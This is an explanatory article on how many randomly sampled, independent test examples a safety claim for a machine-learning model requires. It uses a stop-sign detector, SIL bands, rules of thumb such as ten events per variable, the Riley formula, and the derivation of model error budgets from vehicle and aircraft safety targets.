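# How Many Labelled Examples a Safety Claim for a Machine-Learning Model Needs

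## What a safety claim states and which examples can support it

A safety claim for a machine-learning model says, with a given level of confidence, that the model fails no more often than a given rate under given conditions. Engineers make such claims about models whose mistakes can injure people, such as those used in cars or hospitals, and support the claims largely with labelled examples. A labelled example is an input paired with the answer accepted as correct for it, such as a photograph of a junction with a note that a stop sign stands there. Labelling takes time and money, so developers want to know early how many examples they will need.

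Suppose a manufacturer claims, at 95% confidence, that the camera software in its cars misses at most 1 stop sign in 1,000 on the roads where the cars will drive. The smallest test that can support this claim uses about 3,000 images of stop signs picked at random from those roads, and the software must find the sign in every one. Software that missed exactly 1 sign in 1,000 would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so a pass supports the claim at 95% confidence. If the software misses even one sign, the tester needs more images.

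### The five elements of the claim

The figure of 3,000 depends on what counts as a failure, what counts as a demand, the operating distribution, the target rate and the confidence level.

A failure is an output that the safety analysis counts as dangerous, which may be only some of the model's errors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector for public streets in Germany. The detector fails only if it misses a sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. A false alarm is an error but not a failure, so the test needs no images without stop signs. Another analyst might decide that braking for a sign that isn't there is dangerous too, since the car behind may not stop in time. The manufacturer would then have to support a second claim, which at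 the same rate and confidence would require another 3,000 images, all of roads without stop signs.

A demand is one occasion on which the model must act correctly. For the detector, this could be a single image or a whole approach to a sign, during which the camera might take 30 images. If each approach is one demand, the test needs 3,000 approaches, which means labelling about 90,000 images. A team that collected 3,000 images from 100 approaches would have only 100 demands. If the model failed on none of them, the test would support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 100.

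The operating distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and the target of 1 in 1,000 is an average over it. If a tenth of all stop signs come up at night, a detector could miss 1 in 100 of those, miss none by day, and still meet the target. A random sample of 3,000 stop sign images would include about 300 taken at night, enough to support a claim of 1 in 100 for night driving. To claim 1 in 1,000 at night, a manufacturer needs 3,000 night images.

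The number of examples needed depends most on the target rate, the highest failure rate that the claim allows. The number rises in inverse proportion to that rate, so at 95% confidence a target of 1 in 100 takes about 300 examples and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. For a target of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99% raises the number from about 3,000 to about 4,600, and 99.99% takes about 9,200. Kläs and colleagues set a target of 2 in 1,000 at 99.99% confidence and assume a test set of 100,000 sign images, on which the detector may miss at most 148. That limit, about 1.5 in 1,000, is set below the target to allow for the chance that the sample happened to be an easy one.

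Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts a claim of this kind into symbols. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the operating domain. Let A(i) be 1 if the input meets the assumptions of the claim (there is a stop sign, and the car is on a public road) and 0 if it does not. Let G(i) be 1 if the model's output meets the safety guarantee (the detector reports the sign) and 0 otherwise. The model is acceptably safe if

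Σ P(i)·A(i)·G(i) / Σ P(i)·A(i) ≥ AC

where both sums run over all possible inputs and AC is the acceptance criterion, 0.999 for the stop-sign claim. Nobody can compute these sums, so testers use a measured failure rate in their place: the number of tested inputs on which the guarantee failed, divided by the number tested. This count gives every tested input the same weight. It approximates the formula only if the tester picks inputs about as often as they occur in use, and Burton points out that for something like autonomous driving nobody can characterise P perfectly.

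### Why a fixed program has a failure rate at all

A trained detector is software that, in the same state, always gives the same answer for the same image, so whether it has a failure probability is not obvious. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, calls failures caused by design faults "systematic" to distinguish them from random hardware breakdowns. According to the standard's fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer may still claim the target failure rate if it has met all the standard's requirements, including measures for avoiding and controlling design faults.

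Kläs and colleagues argue that models built from data need a different treatment. Such a model will very probably still contain some faults, and statistical methods can estimate how often real use will trigger them. On this view, the randomness comes from the road, because nobody knows which sign the car will meet next, in which light, or behind which branch. The failure rate therefore depends on both the detector and its surroundings.

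The argument therefore needs test examples that arrive the way real demands do. Statisticians call the required property "independent and identically distributed". Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, which for a safety claim must be the operating distribution. They are independent if the selection of one does not affect the selection of another. Thirty images from one approach are not independent, since a branch that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. The effective sample size is the number of independent, randomly drawn examples that would give as much information as the actual sample. For those thirty images, it may be close to one.

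Random samples are hard to get. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, describe a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample, though only for that hospital. For most vision tasks, they doubt that anyone can assemble a representative test set. They also ask whether a billion images would be enough for a population of 10²⁰. A billion would be enough if the sample were random, because precision depends on the number of images drawn and hardly at all on the fraction of the population they make up. Their objection is serious for sets gathered by web search or convenience, and enlarging such a set does not resolve it.

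### Training examples and test examples

Developers use labelled examples for two purposes. The model learns from the training set. The team keeps the test set out of all development and uses it to estimate how often the finished model fails. "How much data do we need?" can therefore mean "how many training examples will make the detector good enough?" or "how many test examples will show that it is?", and answering one question doesn't answer the other. The figure of 3,000 test images follows from the claim alone, so it is the same whether the training set held ten thousand images or ten million. The number of training images needed can't be calculated from the claim, because it depends on how hard the task is, how the model is designed, how good the labels are and how closely the training images resemble the roads.

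The size of a training set is not evidence about a detector's failure rate, although a larger set usually makes a better detector. Two teams could each train on a million images and end up with very different failure rates in a wet country if one team's set had hardly any images taken in rain. Good results on the training images don't establish the failure rate either, because a large neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, including wrong labels, and still fail on new ones. Kläs and colleagues argue more generally that work during construction can avoid and remove faults but gives no evidence of how often the remaining ones will become active.

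Test examples can no longer support a safety claim once they have guided development. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask teams to keep three sets apart: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' checks, and verification data, used to test the model only after the developers judge it fit for release. They want information about the verification data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise find a model that gets those examples right but fails on others of the same kind.

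Choosing among versions of a detector by their results on the same test also weakens the safety claim, even if nobody looks at an individual image. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each of which misses just over 1 sign in 1,000. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-image test by luck. If the versions' misses fall on unrelated images, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same signs, which lowers this figure, but a team that ships whichever version passed still cannot claim 95% confidence. To claim that, it needs to test the chosen version on 3,000 images that were not used to choose it.

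Hawkins and colleagues want the verification set to test the model "to breaking point", with a particular focus on challenging conditions such as fog and ice together. Such a set is good for finding faults, but it does not fully support the stop-sign claim because it doesn't measure the model's failure rate on the road. A manufacturer that wants to state a rate also needs a random sample, kept just as secret from the developers.

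### Confidence and residual risk

The confidence level describes how reliable the testing method is. At 95% confidence, if testers repeated the test many times with fresh random images and calculated an upper bound on the failure rate each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true rate.

This is different from a 95% probability that the detector meets its target, though people often read it that way. If 100 suppliers each submit a detector that misses 1.1 signs in 1,000, slightly too many, about four of the detectors will pass the 3,000-image test by luck, and the claim will be false for all four. The probability that a detector which passed is good enough depends on how good the submitted detectors were to begin with. A Bayesian analysis can calculate that probability, but only from an explicit assumption about the quality of the submitted detectors.

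Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, including what the tests could not rule out. Some of it remains even when the claim is true. If 1,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, they pass 10,000 signs in total, and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 allows ten misses a day. Not every miss leads to a crash, since a map, another sensor or the driver may catch it. There is also residual risk because the detector may have passed the test by luck, or a car may leave the conditions that the claim covers. Kläs and colleagues give the examples of a German car that crosses into France and a stop sign with a new design. They suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended conditions and count all of these as failures, since nobody has tested them. The test must then show a failure rate of at most 0.15% inside the intended conditions, rather than 0.2%.

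### Target rates in use

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (least demanding) to SIL 4. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the SIL bands per demand and per hour from the process-industry standard IEC 61511, which follows IEC 61508 here. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the same per-demand bands. The lower ends of the SIL 4 bands match the IEC text, which allows no single system a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. For civil aircraft, the training company Sofema Aviation (2024) gives the probability bands per flight hour.

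| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed for the top of the per-demand band, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |
| Aviation, "remote" | – | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | – |
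| Aviation, "extremely remote" | – | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Aviation, "extremely improbable" | – | 10⁻⁹ or less | – |

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is an overall accident rate divided by the number of failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from one accident per 10 million flight hours for all systems together and assumes that a large aircraft has 100 such conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's current guidance, also relates the probability of a failure condition to its severity, though applicants may show compliance in other ways.

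The SIL that a claim appears to meet depends heavily on whether failures are counted per demand or per hour. Engineers use the table's per-demand column for functions that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the per-hour column for functions that work continuously. For anything in between, IEC 61511 permits both. The rate of dangerous events equals the demand rate times the probability of failure per demand. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, a pressure-relief function on a gas flare may therefore fail in 5 of 1,000 demands if there are two demands a year, but in only 5 of 10,000 if there are twenty. By the per-demand column, the stop-sign claim sits on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But a car that meets two stop signs per hour of driving would miss 2 × 10⁻³ signs per hour at that rate, 200 times the upper limit of SIL 1. This doesn't rule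 the detector out, because a SIL applies to a whole safety function, but something else in the car would have to catch most of the detector's misses.

Human operators reach the SIL 1 band at best. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action on 1 demand in 10, and accepts claims of no better than 1 in 100.

Error rates on ordinary benchmarks fall near the weak end of the table. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, Goldman and Tsotsos put the error rate of the best classifiers at about 1 in 100, even when a classifier may offer five guesses per photograph. That is ten times the rate in the stop-sign claim, but the comparison is rough. The ImageNet figure counts every mistake, harmless or not, on photographs that weren't sampled from roads, so a manufacturer can't convert it into a rate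 of missed stop signs.

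## Rules of thumb for dataset size and why they fail

Developers often have to choose a number of examples before anyone has set a target rate or a confidence level, so many use a rule of thumb. Common ones are ten events per variable, ten examples per parameter, 1,000 images per class, a sample of 30, and an 80/20 split between training and test data. None of these rules can show that a model fails rarely enough, though each can be reasonable advice for a narrower problem, such as keeping a small medical model stable.

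### Ten events per variable

Medical researchers apply this rule to logistic regression, a method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as death within ten years, from a few variables such as age or diabetes. The method gives each variable a coefficient, a number that shows how strongly it raises or lowers the odds of the outcome. An "event" is a case of the rarer outcome. If 40 of 1,000 patients die, the study has 40 events, and the rule allows four variables. The 960 survivors don't add to this count, because the study has much less information about patients who died.

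Researchers usually cite *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable* (Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues, 1996) for the figure of ten events per variable, although according to the paper, Harrell and colleagues had already recommended 10 to 20 "on theoretical grounds". The data came from a heart surgery trial with 673 patients, of whom 252 died within ten years. The model used seven variables to predict death, so there were 36 events per variable. Peduzzi and colleagues treated the coefficients from the full trial as the truth. They then drew artificial samples of 673 patients with fewer deaths, ranging from two events per variable (14 deaths) through ten (70 deaths) to 25. At each of six settings, they drew 500 samples, refitted the model to each and compared its coefficients with those from the full trial.

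Peduzzi and colleagues saw no major problems with ten or more events per variable, where the average error of each coefficient was within about 10% of the true value. With two events per variable, the fitting procedure failed to converge in about a quarter of the samples, and the coefficients for heart failure and for the number of diseased arteries were on average 30% and 40% too large.

The average error can be small even when errors in individual samples are large. Even at 25 events per variable, two of the seven coefficients were wrong by more than 100% in about a fifth of the samples. The simulation covered only one trial and one set of variables, and it measured the accuracy of coefficients, not of predictions. A model with accurate coefficients can still make many wrong predictions, because its variables may explain only a small part of the variation in survival.

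Later simulations produced conflicting findings. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, found acceptable results in a range of circumstances with fewer than ten events per variable, and concluded that researchers could relax the rule. Courvoisier, Combescure and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of logistic regression modeling*, found that substantial problems can remain with more than ten.

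To explain the disagreement, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each. They traced part of it to "separation", which happens when the variables divide the two outcomes perfectly, for example if every diabetic patient in a small sample died and everyone else survived. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, and the software either fails or returns an arbitrary large number. Researchers usually discard such datasets, and so lose the ones with the strongest apparent effects. The measured error therefore depends on how they detect separation. In one scenario with four events per variable and a true coefficient of about 1.4, the average error was less than 0.2 under one detection method and more than 40 under another.

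The simulations also showed that the error depends on more than events per variable. At a fixed number of events per variable, the error fell when the dataset had more patients without the event, and it rose when the variable's true effect was stronger. A better fitting method could also reduce the error without more patients. With 6 to 10 events per variable, standard fitting exaggerated the coefficients by about 8% on average, and a correction published by the statistician David Firth in 1993 reduced this to less than 1%. Van Smeden and colleagues called the evidence for the rule weak, but they did not study predictions either. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016) studied predictions in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, using more than 2 million patient records, and concluded that adequate size is "not simply related" to events per variable.

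### Flexible methods and the figure of 200

Basic logistic regression only adds up the effects of its variables, so it can fit few chance patterns in the data. Neural networks, support vector machines and random forests (which combine many decision trees) can fit much more complicated patterns, so one would expect them to need more examples. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) tried to measure how many more in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They took the records of three groups of patients with cancer or head injuries, copied each group 6 to 20 times, and generated new outcomes for the copies. Then they trained models on larger and larger parts of one half of the data and tested them on the other half.

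They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model's "optimism" is its AUC on the training patients minus its AUC on the test patients. The researchers counted a method as having enough data once its optimism fell below 0.01, a limit they call "admittedly arbitrary".

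Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable, two to five times the usual rule of 10. The three flexible methods still showed high optimism above 200 events per variable. On the cancer data, a random forest's optimism fell below the limit in only one of five settings, where it took 850 events per variable.

A random forest with fewer than 200 events per variable may still be useful. High optimism means that results on the training patients are misleading, and a random forest can come close to memorising its training data. On the test patients, the random forests performed about as well as logistic regression, though they needed more data to reach their best level. A team that judges its model on separate test data avoids being misled by optimism, however large it is. The test was probably easier than one on new patients, though, because copies of the same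 patient could end up in both the training and test halves.

More than 200 events per variable has nevertheless become a rule of thumb itself. Senior, Fanshawe and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health*, cite it from guidance on appraising prediction models, but concede that events per variable is "to some extent an arbitrary measure".

### The Riley formula

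In 2019, Riley and colleagues proposed a calculation to replace the rule, which Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*. For a yes-or-no outcome, its main formula is

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

- n is the number of patients needed to develop the model.
- p is the number of coefficients that the researcher will consider, including any that later drop out. A variable with three categories counts as two.
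- S is the shrinkage factor. Overfitting makes coefficients too large, and S is the number by which one must multiply them so that they suit new patients. The usual choice is 0.9, a reduction of 10%.
- R² is the Cox–Snell R², which measures how much better the model predicts than a guess that gives everyone the average risk. Zero means no better. When half the patients are ill, it cannot exceed 0.75. The researcher has to estimate it in advance.
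- ln is the natural logarithm.

Overfitting makes a model look better on its training patients than it is, so its R² on them will be about R²/S. The total evidence in the training data is therefore −n ln(1 − R²/S). The expected shrinkage factor is 1 minus the number of coefficients divided by this total, and solving that equation for n gives the formula.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a screening model for lung cancer*, used the method to plan a breath test for lung cancer. They had 22 candidate variables, set R² to 0.1 and S to 0.9, and expected half of the participants to have cancer. R²/S is then 0.111, and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.1178. Multiplying this by S − 1, or −0.1, gives 0.01178, and dividing 22 by 0.01178 gives 1,868 participants. Ten events per variable would require 220 people with cancer and therefore 440 participants, less than a quarter as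 many.

The required sample size depends heavily on the inputs. If the variables predicted cancer better, with an R² of 0.2, about 880 patients would be enough. With an R² of 0.05, the study would need about 3,850. If R² stayed at 0.1 but S were raised to 0.95, it would need about 3,960.

Riley's method can also give fewer than ten events per variable. Dhiman and colleagues work through a case with 19 coefficients, an R² of 0.356 and an outcome that affects 18.5% of patients. The formula gives 378 patients. The method also requires 488 patients to limit how far the model's explanatory power on the training data exceeds its true value, and 232 to estimate the average risk to within 5 percentage points. The study needs the largest of these, 488 patients, of whom about 91 would have the outcome. That is 4.8 events per coefficient, compared with about 42 in the breath study, so no single number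 of events per variable would have suited both.

Having enough patients didn't make the breath test reliable elsewhere. Li and colleagues added 10% to the calculated size because they were using machine learning, and recruited 2,043 people. In cross-validation at the hospital that supplied the training data, the model detected 87% of cancers. At a second hospital it detected 68%, missing 51 of 158, and the AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.771. This may have happened because the model had learned to recognise traces of food. At the first hospital, 83% of the healthy participants had fasted before the test, compared with 38% of the cancer patients. At the second, hardly anyone in either group had fasted, so that clue would have been useless. Riley's formula can't protect against this, because it assumes that new patients resemble the old ones.

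The extra 10% was a guess, because Riley and colleagues developed their formula for regression. In 2024, Stahl wrote in *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning* that nobody had yet assessed or extended such calculations for more complex models, and that simulations suggested those models need larger samples. As a practical alternative, Stahl describes adding data in steps and tracking how performance changes, as in a learning curve.

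### How researchers choose a size in practice

Most published studies give no reason for their size. In a 2023 review, Dhiman and colleagues found that nine of 119 studies from July 2020 gave one. They could apply Riley's method to 94 of the studies, and 69 of those had used too few patients. The typical study needed 971 patients and fell 387 short. Mallett, Royston and colleagues (2010) reported in *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* that 36 of 47 studies from 2005 also gave no reason for their size.

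Researchers also tend to use the least data per variable for the methods that need the most. In *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 cancer studies. The median number of events per variable was 8 for regression, 3.4 for other single models such as neural networks, and 1.7 for combinations of models such as random forests.

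Some papers from 2026 justify their sample size with an even weaker rule of five events per variable. *Etiological study of pulmonary infections following solid organ transplantation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had 72 events and 11 variables in its final model, or 6.5 events per variable. Jiang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is below ten but call the sample "fundamentally reasonable" because it exceeds five. The rule of five may come from simulations by Vittinghoff and McCulloch, who saw severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable.

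Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Machine learning-based prediction model for bronchoalveolar lavage efficacy in severe pneumonia*, divided their 32 events by five and concluded that their final model could contain six variables. But they chose those six from 13 candidates, and searching through many candidates causes overfitting because some will look useful by chance. Moons, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, therefore count every variable the researchers considered, which gives the pneumonia study about 2.5 events per variable.

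Researchers sometimes confuse events with patients too. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a study of patients having major stomach or oesophageal surgery, was designed to have ten patients per variable and ended up with 115 patients. Only 18 had the outcome being modelled, which left about three events for each of the model's six variables. The researchers point out the mistake and treat the model as exploratory.

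### Ten examples per parameter

Machine-learning developers have a similar rule, with parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of variables and all examples in place of events. FastML's *How much data is enough?* credits the rule to an online course by Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech, who recommends about ten examples for each degree of freedom, meaning each quantity that training can adjust independently. A simple linear model has roughly as many degrees of freedom as input columns.

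For ordinary linear regression, the advice has a mathematical basis. With p coefficients and n examples, the expected squared error on new cases is about (1 + p/n) times the error that would remain with unlimited data. Ten examples per coefficient therefore bring the expected error to within about 10% of that minimum. But the minimum itself may be far too high for the task, and the rule can't be used to estimate it.

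The rule fails for models with many parameters. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million, so the rule would require 250 million photographs. Its developers trained it successfully on about 1.3 million. Parameter count is a poor guide here because training methods can favour simple solutions, for instance by penalising large coefficients, which leaves the model with much less freedom than its size suggests. FastML describes a text classifier with more than a million input columns that reached 96% accuracy after training on only 15,000 documents.

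The text classifier reached 96% accuracy with far less data than the rule requires, but it still made 4 errors in 100. The stop-sign claim allows 1 miss in 1,000, so the classifier's error rate was 40 times as high as that limit.

### Images per class, samples of 30 and the 80/20 split

The rule of 1,000 images per class is probably popular largely because of ImageNet, whose best-known training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. That number is plausible for training an image classifier from scratch if the classes are about as hard to tell apart as ImageNet's. A team may need far fewer images if it starts from a network already trained on other photographs, or far more if the model must recognise signs in fog. The rule also doesn't account for variation within a class. If a tenth of the 1,000 stop-sign images were taken at night, the model has only 100 night-time examples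 to learn from.

A sample of 30 is a convention from introductory statistics. If you repeatedly take samples of about 30 measurements, such as people's heights, the sample averages usually form roughly a bell curve, so a simple formula gives the margin of error. The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If a detector misses 1 sign in 1,000, a random sample of 30 images will contain no misses 97% of the time. The usual margin of error for a measured rate r is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is zero, wrongly implying that the detector is certain never to miss a sign. Textbooks commonly advise using the formula only when the sample should contain at least five or ten failures, which here means 5,000 to 10,000 images.

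An 80/20 split sets the proportions of a dataset but not its size. Jiang and colleagues describe their 4:1 split as "widely adopted", and it sensibly leaves most of the data for training while keeping some for an independent test. To get 3,000 random stop-sign images for testing, a manufacturer would need 15,000 in all. With 500 images it would have 100 for testing, and with 10 million it would have 2 million, most of which could have gone into training.

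Another rule applies only to test data. Moons and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without for checking a finished medical model. The table shows the strongest claim such test sets could support if the model made no misses and the test cases were a random sample from real use.

| Test set | Cases the model could miss | Lowest miss rate it can support at 95% confidence |
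| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7:3 split | 13 | 20.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 4:1 split | 19 | 14.6% |
| A sample of 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 patients with the outcome | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 images of one class, all used for testing | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| The stop-sign test | 3,000 | 0.1% |

### What the rules leave out

The rules are useful for planning a first experiment. A thousand images per class are often enough to show whether a task is feasible and which mistakes the model makes, and the result can be the first point on a learning curve. An ordinary regression model may be unstable with fewer than ten events per variable. Thirty random test images can expose a very bad detector, since one that misses 1 sign in 10 has a 96% chance of missing at least one of them. An 80/20 split is fine when the smaller part is large enough for its purpose.

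These rules are a poor basis for a safety claim because none of them includes a target failure rate or a confidence level. Each gives the same number whether the manufacturer claims 1 missed sign in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and whether it claims this with 95% or 99% confidence. The "rule of three" is an exception. It is derived from probability, and divides three by the target failure rate to approximate the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence. Riley's formula is much better reasoned than the rules it replaces, but it doesn't include a target failure rate either, because its purpose is to limit overfitting.

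The images-per-class rule also does not account for the operating distribution. A thousand photographs of stop signs taken on one sunny afternoon satisfy it as well as a thousand drawn at random from a year of driving.

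## From a system safety target to an error rate for the model

The stop-sign claim allows 1 miss in 1,000. A manufacturer has to derive that number from a safety target, which usually limits the accidents of the whole vehicle. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times safer than a human driver, who by their figures has a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours. The car may then collide at most once in 1 million to 10 million hours. That limit covers every cause of a collision, so missed signs may account for only part of it. But most missed signs harm nobody, so the detector may miss signs far more often than the car may collide.

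Four numbers connect the vehicle's target to the model's:

q = R × s / (d × c)

- q is the highest failure rate per demand that the model may have.
- R is the accident rate per hour that the whole vehicle may have.
- s is the share of R that engineers allot to the model.
- d is the number of demands per hour.
- c is the probability that a model failure on one demand leads to an accident.

Suppose R is one accident in a million hours, the detector is allowed a tenth of that rate, and the car meets two stop signs an hour. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 then meets the target only if at most 1 missed sign in 20,000 leads to an accident. If 1 missed sign in 100 does, the detector may miss only 1 sign in 200,000, and the smallest test grows from 3,000 images to 600,000.

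### Dividing the permitted risk

The work starts with a list of hazards, the dangerous situations the vehicle could get into, such as not braking for a stopped car or turning left in front of an oncoming one. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) divide the permitted probability of a crash among these hazards and reserve some of it for crashes that nobody foresaw. One guide to the size of the reserve is an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would suggest reserving 0.6%. This estimate holds only if automated cars crash in the same ways as human-driven ones.

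Engineers then divide each hazard's budget among its causes, often with a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its causes branching out below. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add, so the total must stay within the budget. If two things must go wrong together, such as a detector missing a sign and the driver overlooking it, their probabilities multiply, provided the two are independent. A budget of 1 in a million could then allow each a probability of 1 in 1,000.

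In aviation, analysts usually state the probability of the top event per flight or per flight hour, according to the software company PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*. They also need to know how long each part is exposed to failure, because a function that matters only during taxiing can cause harm only during those minutes.

A fault tree shows whether the shares fit the budget, but engineers have to choose the shares. Giving the model a stricter one may do little for safety. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated junctions and found that accident risk depended mainly on the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves. When the car detected a hazard correctly and on time, only a policy failure could cause an accident. The policy failed more often after a perception failure, but perception failures were so rare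 that this hardly affected the total.

### Which errors count as failures

The rate also depends on which errors the team counts. Burton's example is the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road", which is too vague to test. Engineers have to add the distance, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

Oboril and colleagues count a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's safety decision, so that the car brakes hard unnecessarily (a false alarm) or fails to brake when it must (a miss). When one car follows another, a miss occurs if the perceived distance is above the required safe distance but the real distance is below it. They call the error severe if the resulting collision could seriously injure or kill someone. Their study of German motorways left out false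 alarms because a false alarm would have to cause more than a second of continuous hard braking to have noticeable consequences.

Oboril and colleagues calculate the collision rate by multiplying the error rate by the probability that the car is in a dangerous situation. They find that, for German motorways, the error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for the car to average a million hours between collisions. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could make both more likely, and the product would then be too low. Their extended model reduces this problem by doing the calculation separately for each speed range and type of driving.

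Missing an object in a single image is often harmless. In a case that Salay and colleagues analyse, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes ten frames a second. A tracking program continues to track the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, the car then crashes if it goes another half second, or five frames, without braking. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses on one approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same limits to a camera-based detector and counts only misses inside a marked region of interest.

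### An aircraft braking system

Pai (2025) works through one such derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, from a safety target for the aircraft to an error rate for a single image. The system detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxies and warns the crew if they approach one. Pai took most of the design and the risk figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024).

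Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the analysts class a missing warning as a minor failure, for which American guidance permits 1 per 1,000 flight hours. An average flight lasts four hours, so the limit is 4 per 1,000 flights. Dmitriev and colleagues allotted a tenth of this, 4 per 10,000 flights, to signs that the model misses. They then halved the figure to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign.

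Aviation practice assigns failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, for which it relies on careful development. Pai instead gives the model a failure probability, as Kläs and colleagues do, and this probability can then go into the fault tree.

The system decides from 12 images. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of about 15 metres per second covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, the network has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at about ten a second. A simple program confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so the system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

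Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If misses are independent, the probability of exactly i misses in 12 images is C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. The probability that the system fails to confirm the sign is the sum of this expression for i from 7 to 12. At p = 0.124, the sum is about 2 in 10,000, which is the limit.

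Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate, the sum is 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. The network's true miss rate may be as high as 0.124, but its measured rate on test images must not exceed 0.1. Pai uses half the gap between these two rates to calculate that a test needs 26,393 independent images.

The permitted miss rate depends strongly on the confirmation rule. The network could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the program required seven. Dmitriev and colleagues required five and used a different probability formula, which gave a permitted miss rate of 19%. By Pai's sum, that rate would produce about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the limit. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there, and Pai's derivation does not yet cover such false alarms.

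### Misses that come together

The 12 images all come from one approach to a sign, so misses are likely to occur together. In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A miss rate of 0.1 per image is then also a failure rate of 0.1 per sign, 500 times the limit.

Much weaker dependence can also push the failure rate over the limit. Suppose 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it every time, and the network misses each image of any other sign independently with probability 0.1. The overall miss rate per image rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009, which few tests would detect, but the system now fails on about 1 sign in 1,000, five times the limit.

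*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) deals with a similar problem by setting aside part of the permitted risk for situations where the vision model can't make safe detections. In Pai's example, independent misses at a rate of 0.1 use a quarter of the limit, which leaves room for at most 1.5 unreadable signs in 10,000.

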